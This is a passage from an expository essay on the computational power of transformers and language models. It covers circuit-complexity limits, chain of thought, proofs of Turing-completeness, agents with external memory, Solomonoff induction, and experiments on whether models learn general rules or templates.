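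*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. The proofs replace each part of each layer with a small circuit and join these circuits. The circuits need majority gates because attention takes averages. The proofs assume that the number of bits of precision in the network's calculations grows only in proportion to log n for an input of n tokens. If the number of bits stays fixed, the network can do no more than circuits without majority gates, which can't tell whether most of the digits in a long string are 1s.

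TC⁰ still includes many problems, such as multiplying long numbers and sorting long lists. A version of the shell game probably lies outside it. Someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps the cups, two at a time. The problem is to find the ball, given its starting position and a list of n swaps.

Following the ball through one swap at a time takes n steps for n swaps. A faster method combines neighbouring pairs of swaps into single rearrangements, then combines those in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps then take ten rounds, and a million take twenty. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, but the model's number of layers is fixed.

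With three or four cups, cleverer circuits can keep the depth constant. With five, the computer scientist David Barrington's work in the 1980s implies that a constant-depth circuit would also solve every problem in the class NC¹, whose circuits may deepen in proportion to log n. Most researchers think NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time, which includes NC¹, might equal TC⁰. The limit on a single pass is firm, but researchers have only conjectured that it excludes the shell game.

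### Chain of thought as a tape

A model that writes a chain of thought can record the ball's position after each swap. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next swap, so a few layers are enough to compute it. A longer list of swaps takes more passes through the network but doesn't require more layers.

The same idea lets a model imitate a Turing machine. Each token records one step of the machine: the symbol it printed, its new state and the direction in which the head moved. The model can't erase its earlier tokens, so the text contains a history of changes to the tape rather than the tape itself. To find out which symbol the machine is scanning now, the model has to reconstruct it:

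1. add up all the head's moves to find its current square;
2. find the most recent step at which the head was on that square;
3. read the symbol that the machine printed there, or the original input if it has not visited the square before.

For example, a language model can simulate a machine that adds one to a binary numeral, starting on the last digit of 1011. The model writes "print 0, move left" twice, which puts the machine on the second digit. The machine has not printed anything there, so the model looks up the original 0 and writes "print 1, stop". Reading the latest symbol for each square gives the answer, 1100.

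How much this adds depends on how long the chain is allowed to be. The table follows Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey. Softmax attention, the kind generally used, gives every position some weight. Average-hard attention, a simplification that makes proofs easier, divides all the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions.

| Length of the chain for an input of n tokens | Attention and precision | What the model can solve |
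|---|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Softmax, precision proportional to log n | Only problems in TC⁰, as with no chain |
| Proportional to n | Average-hard, precision proportional to log n | Every problem solvable in linear time, and none that needs more than quadratic time |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Average-hard, precision proportional to log n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
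| Unlimited | Average-hard with unlimited precision, or softmax with precision proportional to log n | Anything a Turing machine can |

A chain proportional to log n is very short. For an input of a million tokens, log n is about 20 in base two, so the model could write only some fixed multiple of 20 tokens. Following the ball takes a chain proportional to n.

The polynomial limit comes partly from keeping the whole history. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, point out that a model with a context of polynomial length is limited to polynomial time if it never discards anything. A program that counts through every 50-bit number takes about 10¹⁵ steps but needs only 50 bits of working memory. A model that recorded every step would need about 10¹⁵ tokens of context, but one that could discard old steps would need very few.

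The repeated steps don't have to appear as text. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes models that run some of their layers several times before producing a token. Zhu, Peng and colleagues estimate that a token carries about 15 bits, while the internal state of a typical network, with 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each, carries about 40,960. Zhou and Lu prove that, within certain limits, running the layers L times per token can shorten both the chain and the context by a factor of L. Their proof assumes that the model starts with the right entries in its internal memory, and they don't show that reading a prompt would put them there.

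### Four proofs that transformers are universal

In 2021, Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic published a proof that transformers are Turing-complete if they generate text one token at a time and read it back. The proof relies on hard attention and calculations of unlimited precision. Unlimited precision is a strong assumption, because a single number with endless digits could store unlimited information.

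William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal reduced the required numerical precision in 2024. Their proof assumes average-hard attention and precision that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. They proved that models using a chain of thought of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. The model rereads the whole chain, so its context has to grow with the running time.

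In 2025, Qian Li and Yuyi Wang removed the need for precision to grow. Every value in their transformer has a fixed number of bits, so the trained part of the network stays the same size however long the input is. The transformer simulates a machine that stores its memory in queues, reading symbols from the front and adding new ones at the back. Each attention head looks back a fixed distance, from the back of a queue to the front. That distance depends on the queue's length, so the context window and positional encoding must suit the amount of memory the computation will use.

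The fourth proof, by Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues (2025), shows that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function, given a suitable prompt for that function. The prompt serves as the description that a universal Turing machine reads from its tape. According to the survey's classification, the proof assumes average-hard attention, unlimited precision and a chain of unlimited length. It establishes only that suitable prompts exist.

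All four proofs use network parameters chosen by hand, so they show what some transformer could do without showing that any existing model can do it.

### Making Gemini follow 2,027 rules

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) used an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, to run a Lag system. The logician Hao Wang introduced Lag systems, which are related to Post's productions, in 1963. At each step, a Lag system reads the first few symbols of a string, finds the rule for them, adds the rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol.

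A Lag system treats its string as a loop, and three rules that look at two symbols at a time can move a marker around it. In these rules, x and y stand for any symbols, and * is the marker:

- `x y` → `x`
- `x y*` → `x*`
- `x* y` → `x`

The first rule turns `a b c* d` into `b c* d a`. The next gives `c* d a b*`, and the last gives `d a b* c`. The marker has moved one place to the left, from c to b.

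Moving the marker to the right is much harder. Each rule replaces the first symbol based on its right-hand neighbour, so information travels only leftwards, and a signal has to go around the whole loop to reach the next symbol on the right. Schuurmans and colleagues do this with a fast signal and a slow one, which they compare to the hands of a clock. On a string of n symbols, one move to the right takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1 steps, or 980,201 steps for 100 symbols.

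Once a marker can move both ways, it can serve as the head of a Turing machine. Schuurmans and colleagues applied their method to a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols, which Turlough Neary and Damien Woods had published in 2009. The result was a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. Some rules add two symbols instead of one, because otherwise the string could never grow.

They then wrote a single system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before its input, to make Gemini apply the rules. Each step depends on only two symbols, so there were finitely many cases to check. Gemini applied all 2,027 rules correctly when it always chose its most probable output. If it always gives the same output for the same input, it will therefore simulate the universal machine correctly for any number of steps.

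This result holds for an existing model with its parameters unchanged, but the way of running the model is unusual. A language model normally predicts the token that follows the text in its window. Here, a program around Gemini adds the model's output to the end of a string that may be far longer than the window, then moves the window along by one symbol. The program therefore provides the repetition and the unlimited memory, while Gemini provides the list of rules. A look-up table with 2,027 rows would work equally well in Gemini's place, so we can learn little from the result about what else Gemini can do.

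Schuurmans and colleagues also prove a converse. Any language model that always gives the same output for the same window is equivalent to a Lag system with one rule for each possible window. In this sense, every such model is a rewriting system. But the Lag system has as many rules as a look-up table of every possible window would have entries, so the equivalence doesn't help explain how the model works.

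### How a long input dilutes each token

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that one transformer can't carry out a Turing machine's computation on inputs of every length if nothing about it changes and it calculates with a fixed number of digits. This is true however long its chain of thought is.

In the sum 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, every additional 1 changes the answer. A common way of encoding positions represents the distance between two tokens as a set of angles, which eventually repeat when stored with a fixed number of digits. The sums inside the attention mechanism also become too large to represent, or individual terms become so small that they round to zero. Qiao and colleagues show that two sufficiently long strings of 1s added together, of different lengths, will then produce exactly the same internal state at the last token.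 The model writes the same next token for both, and the same tokens after that, so it gives both the same answer.

Unlimited precision avoids rounding, but softmax attention still spreads its weight over the whole text. If the best match scores 12 and every other position scores 3, the best match gets more than 99.9% of the weight when there is one other position, but less than 1% when there are a million.

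Qiao and colleagues turned this into a general limit. If one token changes, other than the last, the model's output scores change by at most

C × (ln n)^(L−1) ÷ n

where n is the length of the text, L is the number of layers, and C depends on the transformer but not on the text. After the first layer, a change in one token has an effect of at most about 1/n on the last position. Each further layer also collects the smaller effects on all the positions in between, which adds a factor of ln n. Qiao and colleagues constructed transformers that come within a constant factor of the limit, so a general proof can't do much better.

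Leaving out C, the limit for a two-layer transformer is about 0.007 for a thousand tokens and 0.000014 for a million. But Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Qiao and colleagues used in their experiments, has 32 layers, and (ln n)³¹ stays larger than n until n reaches about 10⁶⁸. The formula eventually goes to zero, but it gives no information about such a model on any text that could exist.

Two further theorems use this limit. The first assumes the model is confident, meaning its chosen token always scores higher than the next best by at least a fixed amount. In a long enough calculation, changing one digit barely affects the scores, so a confident model keeps choosing the same tokens even when the correct answer has changed. Therefore, no fixed transformer can confidently do arithmetic of every length, even with unlimited precision.

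The second theorem drops the confidence requirement but adds two conditions. Training must give each exact setting of the parameters probability zero, and the model may use only a limited number of different chains of thought, fewer than roughly √n for arithmetic on an input of length n. Under these conditions, training has zero probability of producing a transformer that works for every input length. The theorem does not carry over to real computers, because they store each parameter in a finite number of bits and so allow only finitely many settings. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision is Turing-complete without these assumptions.

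### Agents with a memory outside the model

The same paper proves that agents are Turing-complete, even if the transformers inside them calculate with limited precision. The agent in the proof keeps the Turing machine's tape in an external memory and repeats a short cycle:

1. a transformer decides whether to stop;
2. a tool finds the machine's current state in the memory, along with the scanned symbol and its left-hand neighbour;
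3. a transformer works out the new state, the symbol to print and the direction in which to move;
4. a tool writes the result back in the same place.

A single transformer can both work out the machine's steps and decide whether to stop, if the prompt indicates which to do. The tools only search for text, replace it and tidy it up, and they are the same for every Turing machine. The transformer reads only a few symbols to work out a step, so neither the repeating angles nor the dilution matters. It reads the whole memory to decide whether to stop, but only has to check whether the machine's halting state appears there. If the machine takes t steps, the agent checks whether to stop at most t + 1 times.

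In effect, this agent is a rewriting system that keeps its list of templates inside a transformer. As in the experiment with Gemini, the model supplies the rules, while the memory is outside the model.

Qiao and colleagues also compared agents with single models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. The single model had to answer in one response but could reason in writing first. The agent carried out one operation at a time. Given 15/5 + 19/3, for example, it replaced 15/5 with 3, wrote the second division as the fraction 19/3, and added the two to get 28/3. The agent's tools copied numbers in and out of memory but did no arithmetic and didn't choose the next operation.

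Accuracy generally fell for both agents and single models as the expressions got longer, but the agents' lead grew. At 30 operators, the agents were ahead by 23 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B, 18 points with Qwen3-8B and 35 points with GLM-4.5-Air. Across all lengths, GLM-4.5-Air got 83.4% right as an agent and 72.9% right alone. The agent made 126 mathematical errors, compared with 341 for the single model, but 90 of its answers ended too early or had the wrong format, compared with 11. On short expressions, the agents sometimes did no better than the single models, or did worse, because each extra call was another chance to make a mistake.

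These results show that dividing up a calculation can help, but they don't test the theorems, which concern inputs of unlimited length. An expression with 30 operators takes up little of a modern context window. The comparison was also uneven, because a single model could write at most 1,024 tokens, whereas an agent could write up to 512 in each of two calls for every operator. The difference in token limits probably explains little of the gap in results for GLM-4.5-Air, since only 11 of its 352 errors as a single model came from reaching the limit or using the wrong format.

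### Why the proofs don't contradict one another

Qiao and colleagues keep everything about the transformer fixed except the length of the text. In each positive result, something else can grow or attention works differently.

Pérez and his colleagues used hard attention, which gives all the weight to the best match, so competing tokens don't dilute it. Merrill and Sabharwal also let the precision grow, which matters for softmax attention too. In a text of n tokens, one token's influence may shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, but a network whose precision grows with log n can still detect a difference of that size. Its confidence may approach zero as the text gets longer, and the theorem about confident models rules out only models whose confidence does not approach zero.

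Li and Wang's transformer uses a fixed number of bits, which makes their proof look like the most direct contradiction. But they adjust the window and position encoding to the memory that each computation needs, whereas Qiao and colleagues use one encoding for every length. Running Li and Wang's transformer on a larger problem requires changing those settings, even though the trained parameters stay the same.

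Qiao and colleagues object that many of the earlier proofs describe a family of transformers, one for each input length, whereas people use a single model. They credit this criticism to *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026), which argues that the Turing-completeness of transformers depends heavily on context management, meaning how a system chooses what to include in the model's input at each step. The work on Gemini and the proof about agents both support this argument. In each case, the model computes a step from only a few symbols, and it forms part of a universal computer because another program chooses those symbols and stores the rest.

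Whether a language model is Turing-complete depends on what one counts as the model. A fixed network with fixed precision is not Turing-complete by itself, and neither is one that can see only a limited amount of its own text. The same network can be part of a Turing-complete system if it runs in a loop with an external memory that can grow.

### Complete enough

Like any other physical machine, a language model has limited memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real context window. Suppose a model's input is limited to the last 256,000 tokens and it always outputs the most probable next token. There are finitely many possible windows, so if the model keeps writing for long enough, one must recur, and the output will then repeat forever. An agent's disk will also fill up eventually.

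Brains have the same limitation. A brain has a finite number of cells in a finite space, and most people can't multiply two ten-digit numbers without writing anything down. A person working with a notebook is much like an agent, since both have a small working memory and can read from and write to a larger one.

People can do complex induction even though their memory is finite, which means they aren't Turing-complete in the strict sense. The fact that real transformers aren't strictly Turing-complete is therefore no evidence against the claim that templates are enough. One also can't defend the claim by pointing out that an agent would be universal if its memory were infinite, because every induction anyone has made used limited memory and time.

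A more useful question is what a system can do with the memory, time and reliability it has. Reliability is easy to overlook because the proofs assume that every step is correct. In the Lag system, moving the marker one place to the right takes 980,201 steps for a string of 100 symbols. A model that made one mistake per million steps on average would complete that move without an error only about 38% of the time. Agents can check and correct their work, but checking takes more steps.

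Limits like these affect some inferences much more than others. Mendel's counts would fit on a few pages, well within today's context windows. To infer his factors from them, a system would also need room for some candidate theories and enough reliable steps to compare them. The number of steps depends mostly on how many bad theories the system has to try before it finds a good one.

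## Whether the power to compute brings the power to learn

A proof of Turing-completeness concerns expressivity (what a system could compute with the right parameters or stored rules), not learnability (what it can feasibly learn). How many theories a system has to try depends on which ones it tries first, and the proof doesn't determine that order.

### Four switches and a lamp

Suppose a panel has four switches, each up or down, and a lamp. The switches have 2⁴ = 16 settings. A rule for the lamp specifies whether it is on or off in each setting, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Sixteen templates, one for each setting, can express any of these rules.

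Someone tries ten settings and records whether the lamp comes on each time. Eliminating every rule that disagrees with the record leaves 2⁶ = 64 rules, which differ only on the six untested settings. For each of those settings, 32 of the remaining rules have the lamp on and 32 have it off. A learner that gives all rules equal weight therefore can't predict the eleventh setting better than chance, even if the lamp came on all ten times.

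This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in general form in the 1990s. Averaged over all 65,536 rules, every method of prediction is right about exactly half of the untested settings. A method that predicts patterns will continue does no better than one that predicts they will reverse, because whatever it gains on some rules it loses on others. More data doesn't help with the settings that are still untested. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, and someone who had tested a million would still know nothing about the other 48,576.

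Now suppose the learner starts out preferring simple rules. It gives half its confidence to the ten simplest, in which the lamp is always on, is always off, or follows or reverses a single switch. It spreads the other half evenly over all 65,536 rules. If all ten observations match the rule that the lamp follows the second switch, none of the other nine simple rules can fit them, because each differs from that rule in at least eight settings and only six are untested. The learner's confidence in that rule rises from 5% to about 99%.

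The observations could be the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the preference. These observations also fit a rule that the lamp follows the second switch in the ten tested settings and does the opposite in the other six, much as observed green emeralds fit Goodman's "grue".

Induction can still work in practice. The theorem's average treats every rule as equally likely, but simple rules may be more likely in the actual world. A learner still needs a preference for the rules that are more likely, and being able to express every rule doesn't give it that preference.

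### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's theory of induction is the strongest link between Turing-completeness and induction, because it uses a universal machine to supply both the hypotheses and a preference among them. The hypotheses are all the programs that the machine can run. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore gets 1,024 times the weight.

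To make a prediction, the learner runs every program, discards those whose output conflicts with the data, and adds up the weights of the rest. The weight of a string x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over every program p whose output begins with x

and the probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x followed by 1) ÷ M(x).

A rewriting system can serve as the universal machine, and each program then describes a set of templates. If Mendel's theory is computable, it is already among the hypotheses without anyone having to add it.

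If a program of N bits produces the data, with no randomness, and each symbol is 0 or 1, the learner also makes at most N mistakes, however long the data continue, although they may come late. That program starts with a weight of 2^(−N) and keeps it, because its output always matches the data. The weights of all the programs add up to at most 1 at the start, provided that no program is the beginning of another. The learner predicts whichever symbol has more weight behind it, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. After N mistakes, at most 2^(−N) could be left, which is the true program's weight, so the learner makes no further mistakes.

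For sources that involve chance, a similar bound limits the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, added up over the whole sequence. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, give the bound as K × ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most about 693, even over an infinite sequence.

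However, Solomonoff induction is incomputable. To add up the weights exactly, the learner would have to know which programs will eventually print another symbol and which will run forever without printing one, and no program can work this out in every case. The learner can improve its estimates by running the programs for longer, but it can't tell how close they are, so no template system can carry out this ideal form of induction. This doesn't refute the sufficiency claim, which covers only the inductions that people make, but a real system needs a way to find good hypotheses with less computation.

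Limiting the length and running time of the programs makes the method computable but not practical. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 bits, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 80 trillion years.

The preference also depends on the choice of machine. A program that is short on one universal machine may be long on another, and on a machine with a built-in instruction for "grue", the theory that emeralds are grue could be shorter than the theory that they are green. The two lengths never differ by more than a fixed number of bits, roughly the number needed to translate programs from one machine to the other. With endless data, this fixed difference stops mattering. But Mendel had only a few years of counts, and if the translation takes 200 bits, a theory's weight on one machine may be 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) times its weight on the other.

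Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the predictor also remains universal if the coin-tossing weights are replaced with almost any computable weights that leave every program some chance. Engineers can therefore favour the programs they care about. The result also shows that universality does little to determine which programs get more weight.

### Training networks to predict like Solomonoff

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on the output of random programs to try to approximate Solomonoff induction. They wrote the programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps. Adjusting how they sampled the programs produced 137 times as many interesting ones. The networks received up to 256 symbols of output at a time and learned to predict the next symbol.

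Larger networks did better. The researchers could calculate the best possible predictions for a simpler source, and the largest transformer matched those predictions. Transformers trained on random programs also did slightly better on a set of tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But transformers trained directly on the simpler source or on those tasks failed when sequences were four times as long as in training. The researchers say they can't guarantee that any of the networks are universal, and that random programs rarely resemble the tasks people care about.

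Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, bound the error of a network that comes close to the ideal predictor without reaching it. The gap, η, is the network's expected total extra loss, in bits, over a whole sequence. Averaged over environments in proportion to their weights, the network's total squared error exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most η × ln 2. In a single environment of weight w, though, the extra error can be as large as some constant times η/w. Since w is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the environment's shortest program, this possible extra error roughly doubles with each additional bit.

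The proof uses a predictor that copies the ideal one except after a particular opening string, when it guesses at random. Suppose the ideal predictor gives this opening a probability of one in a billion. Guessing at random for the next ten million symbols then adds at most 0.01 bits to the average loss. But in an environment that always begins with that opening, the predictor always makes those ten million random guesses.

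Li and Teng constructed this worst case and don't report finding it in a trained network. But it shows that a model can have a low average loss and still predict very poorly where the right theory is complex and rare. As a remedy, they propose devoting a fixed share of the training data to a neglected family of environments, though someone would have to identify the family first. The possible damage then depends on that share and no longer on how rare the family was. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, which they then checked and revised.

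Good prediction is also weak evidence that a network has found the program behind its data. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) proposes comparing sequences that are equally random by ordinary statistical measures but differ in the length of the program that produces them. For example, the digits of pi appear random, but a short program can generate them. A predictor that resembled Solomonoff's would eventually predict the digits of pi much better than rolls of a ten-sided die.

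*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) approaches the ideal of Solomonoff's predictor more directly. It treats the ARC puzzles as a compression problem and uses a neural network to approximate the best possible compressor, which would be equivalent to that predictor.

### Learning from worked steps

A theorem about language models seems to show that the power to compute brings the power to learn. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proves that even a linear next-token predictor can efficiently learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, given a suitable set of training texts. A linear predictor is far simpler than a transformer. For each possible next token, it adds up weighted contributions from the tokens so far, and it picks the token with the highest total.

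In a single step, a linear predictor can't even tell whether exactly one of two bits is 1. No choice of weights works, because each bit should count towards a yes when the other is 0 and towards a no when the other is 1. But the predictor can manage it in two steps by writing an intermediate token:

1. Write c = 1 if a + b is at least 2, and otherwise c = 0.
2. Answer yes if a + b − 2c is at least 1.

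If both bits are 1, then c is 1 and the total is 0, so the answer is no. If only one bit is 1, then c is 0 and the total is 1, so the answer is yes.

Malach's proof extends this trick to any efficient computation by converting it into a circuit of such weighted sums, whose size grows only as a fixed power of the running time. The training texts list the value of every gate in the circuit, in order, before the answer. The predictor then has to learn only one weighted sum at a time, which is easy because the texts give the correct result of each.

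The intermediate steps therefore hand the learner most of the algorithm. They show which quantities to calculate and in what order, and they provide separate examples for each. Without them, the theorem fails. Malach cites a result of Leslie Valiant's from 1984 that no method can efficiently learn all efficiently computable functions from inputs and outputs alone. (This relies on standard assumptions from cryptography.)

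Malach's main example is parity. The input is a string of n bits, and the answer is whether the number of 1s in some hidden subset of positions is odd. When trained only on inputs and answers, methods like gradient descent need a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. An exponential such as 2ⁿ reaches about 10¹⁵ at 50 bits. A linear predictor can learn parity efficiently if the training data also includes suitable intermediate tokens, and the number of tokens needed grows only with log n.

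The writer of those tokens must already know the hidden subset. Suppose the subset is positions 3, 7 and 19, and the text records at each step whether the count so far is odd or even. That record changes only at those three positions, so a learner can identify the subset by comparing a few examples.

Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens the length complexity of a task, and shows that it can be traded off against other requirements, such as computation. If each step computes the parity of up to k bits, the chain needs only about n/k steps, but the computation needed to learn a step grows exponentially with k. *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) derives Malach's theorem from a more general result. It also conjectures that a chain of thought helps by splitting a problem into parts that each depend on only a few inputs.

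In one experiment, Malach trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention layers to multiply four-digit numbers. The training texts spelled out long multiplication digit by digit and covered three quarters of all possible pairs. On pairs it had not seen, the network got 96.9% of the products exactly right, compared with a reported 5.3% for GPT-4. The worked steps in the training data evidently mattered more than the network's sophistication.

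The theorem is a strong result about teaching, because it shows that a very simple system can learn from examples any procedure that somebody can already write out. It is much less relevant to discovery. Teaching a system to get from Mendel's counts to his factors would take worked derivations of his theory, which nobody had in 1856. A model can also look for useful steps by trial and error, as reasoning models do when training rewards correct answers, but it then has to do the searching that Malach's texts make unnecessary.

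### How templates shrink what a model must learn

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Parrot Mind* that ordinary text already contains enough structure, in the form of templates, to make learning feasible.

They begin with the number of possible texts. If a model has 10,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of five tokens. By their estimate, GPT-3 had about 10¹¹ parameters and a similar number of training tokens, so it could not have learned separately what follows each sequence. But suppose each token in an answer is either part of a template, which is the same for every problem of that type, or content, which the model copies or adapts from the question. In an answer that begins "let x be the number of rabbits", only "rabbits" is content. The model then has to learn one template for each type of problem, so the amount it must learn grows in proportion to the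 number of types times the length of the answers, rather than exponentially with length.

Templates can also fit inside other templates, which further reduces the number needed. If a solution has six parts and there are ten ways to do each, 60 small templates cover a million types of problem. Yang and colleagues describe this as a reduction from linear to logarithmic growth.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

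- Some ideal way of generating text exists in which the choice of template tokens never depends on the content.
- The model can reproduce a training example perfectly.
- The training data include an example with the same template as the new problem, matching it token by token.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a transformer with the required behaviour exists, but not that training would produce it. They accept that the structure doesn't fit some tasks, such as translation and conversation.

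The assumption about content is doubtful even for simple arithmetic. If a shop gives a discount on orders over £50, the order total determines whether the solution needs an extra step, so changing a number can change the template. One could treat the two cases as different types of problem, but the model would then have to use the content to choose between them.

Counting possible texts shows that a model must exploit some structure in language, which the lamp example shows for learning in general. It doesn't show that the structure has to be a division into template and content, because any compact rule covers exponentially many cases, as the template that sorts As and Bs does.

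Yang and colleagues looked for the division in real models using a task in which the model joins the last letters of several words. They swapped in different words and letters and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each position. If a model had learned the template, its predictions should change where content comes next and stay the same elsewhere. The contrast was weak in the smallest GPT-2 and strong in Llama 2 70B, which also solved the most problems, 28.4%. But OPT-30B separated the two kinds of token almost perfectly and solved no problems, so recognising where the slots are is evidently not enough to fill them correctly.

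Another experiment trained Llama 2 7B on puzzles about counting chickens and rabbits. Varying the content of the training examples improved its accuracy more than replacing random words with synonyms did. This supports the idea that a model learns a template more easily when it sees the slots filled in different ways. Both experiments used problems whose template was in the training data or the prompt. The third assumption does not cover where new templates come from.

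### Adding longer numbers than before

A model that has really learned a procedure should be able to apply it to longer inputs than those it was trained on. Transformers have often failed at this, even with written steps in their training data. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024, presented at ICML 2025), Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues improved performance on longer inputs by changing the format of the steps.

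In a Turing Program, each line copies the previous line with a few small changes, just as each step of a Turing machine changes only a small part of the tape. To add 4324 and 139, the model removes the last digit of each number and records the carry and the result so far:

| Digits left to add | Carry | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 4324 + 139 | – | – |
| 432 + 13 | 1 | 3 |
| 43 + 1 | 0 | 63 |
| 4 + nothing | 0 | 463 |
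| nothing | 0 | 4463 |

Hou and colleagues trained a transformer with 150 million parameters to add numbers of up to 50 digits, and it then added 100-digit numbers correctly 98% of the time. Transformers trained with the same method on numbers of up to 50 digits multiplied 100-digit numbers by one-digit or three-digit numbers with 97% accuracy. Others simulated randomly generated Turing machines on inputs of more than 100 tokens after training on 50.

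Besides the format, the model needed a position encoding in which some attention heads attend only to the few nearest tokens and others ignore position. Earlier work had found this encoding to be good for copying text. Even with both, results on long numbers varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their random starting values.

Any algorithm can be written as a Turing Program, so these results are good evidence that transformers can learn to carry out many procedures. They are weaker evidence that the models learn a procedure in full. Someone who knows how to add can add numbers of any length, given time and paper. The researchers tested addition at up to about twice the training length and found some errors there. They also wrote the steps for each task, as in Malach's theorem, so the models learned to execute an algorithm that someone else had found.

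### Inferring the rules of random languages

Without worked steps, a model has to infer a rule from examples. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) tested this on very simple artificial languages, which they picked at random so that familiar languages would have no advantage.

Each language is the set of strings that a three-state automaton accepts. The automaton reads a string of the letters a, b and c, and each letter either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it finishes in one of them. One such automaton counts a as 0, b as 1 and c as 2, and accepts a string if the total is divisible by three. There are only 78,786 languages of this kind.

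Gupta and colleagues set two tasks. In the completion task, a model saw 30 strings from the language, each ten letters long, and had to complete a new string so that it also belonged to the language. In the labelling task, it saw a single string of 30 letters, with a 1 or a 0 after every letter but the last to show whether the string up to that point belonged, and had to supply the final label.

For comparison, they used n-gram programs. A 6-gram program takes the last five symbols, finds earlier places where the same five occurred, and predicts whatever usually came next. If it finds none, it tries the last four, and so on. This is very shallow template matching, whose only templates are the examples themselves. They also ran a brute-force program that checked every three-state automaton against the examples and predicted by a vote among those that fitted.

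| Method | Completion (% correct) | Labelling (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| 6-gram | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| 4-gram | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| 3-gram | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 82.8 | 86.9 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 81.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Random completion, or always the same label | 53.3 | 68.9 |

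Each model's score is for the better of two prompts, one asking for an immediate answer and one asking the model to reason first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at completion and Qwen 2.5 7B at labelling, but no language model beat the 4-gram program on either task. Reasoning first often lowered scores. GPT-4o's labelling score fell from 83.7% to 67.8%.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models have learned many particular languages but no general theory of language. Their follow-up complicates this conclusion, because GPT-5 could evidently do the reasoning once told what kind of rule to look for. Its score on the labelling task rose to 96.7%, level with brute force, when they told it that a three-state automaton had produced the labels. It did equally well when they described the automaton as a house with three rooms, red or green walls, and portals between the rooms.

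We would expect this from the lamp example. The model has 29 labels. Under ideal conditions, 17 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of 78,786 automata, but if the rule could be anything, even 29 labels would leave the 30th open. The 6-gram program does well because it has a built-in preference for rules in which recent symbols determine the next one, and this suits small automata. GPT-5 had to work out a suitable preference for itself, and mostly didn't until someone supplied it. The hint was less reliable on the completion task, where GPT-5 scored 87.5% with the description of the house but only 66.0% with the description of the automaton.

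The researchers also read 60 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's written solutions for the rooms version of the automaton that checks divisibility by three. Most of them included the rule that the letter a never changes the label, and about half included the rule that b or c after a 1 leads to a 0. A 3-gram program could find both rules. None of the solutions identified the task as adding numbers.

The results for GPT-5, o3-mini and Claude come from only 30 automata in most cases, so their margins of error are wide. GPT-5's true average on the completion task could plausibly be from about 72% to 84%. The scores also may not hold for models released since August 2025. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with newer models, giving them the plain examples without the hint, and to use automata with more states, since most of the languages those automata recognize could not have appeared in any training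 data.

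## Whether templates explain systematic generalisation

A learner needs far fewer examples if what it learns about a word in one sentence carries over to every other sentence. People seem to learn this way. *Generalization without systematicity* (2017) gives the example of an invented adjective, "daxy". Someone who learns what it means can immediately use it in any number of sentences they have never heard.

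The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn based a famous argument about the structure of the mind on the ability to generalise systematically. The argument counts heavily against look-up tables. Whether it also counts against templates depends on how general their slots are and how a learner comes to have them.

### John loves Mary

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) pointed out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this systematicity, and they wanted a theory of the mind to explain why it is no accident. A theory that allows minds capable of both thoughts does not explain systematicity if it equally allows minds capable of only one.

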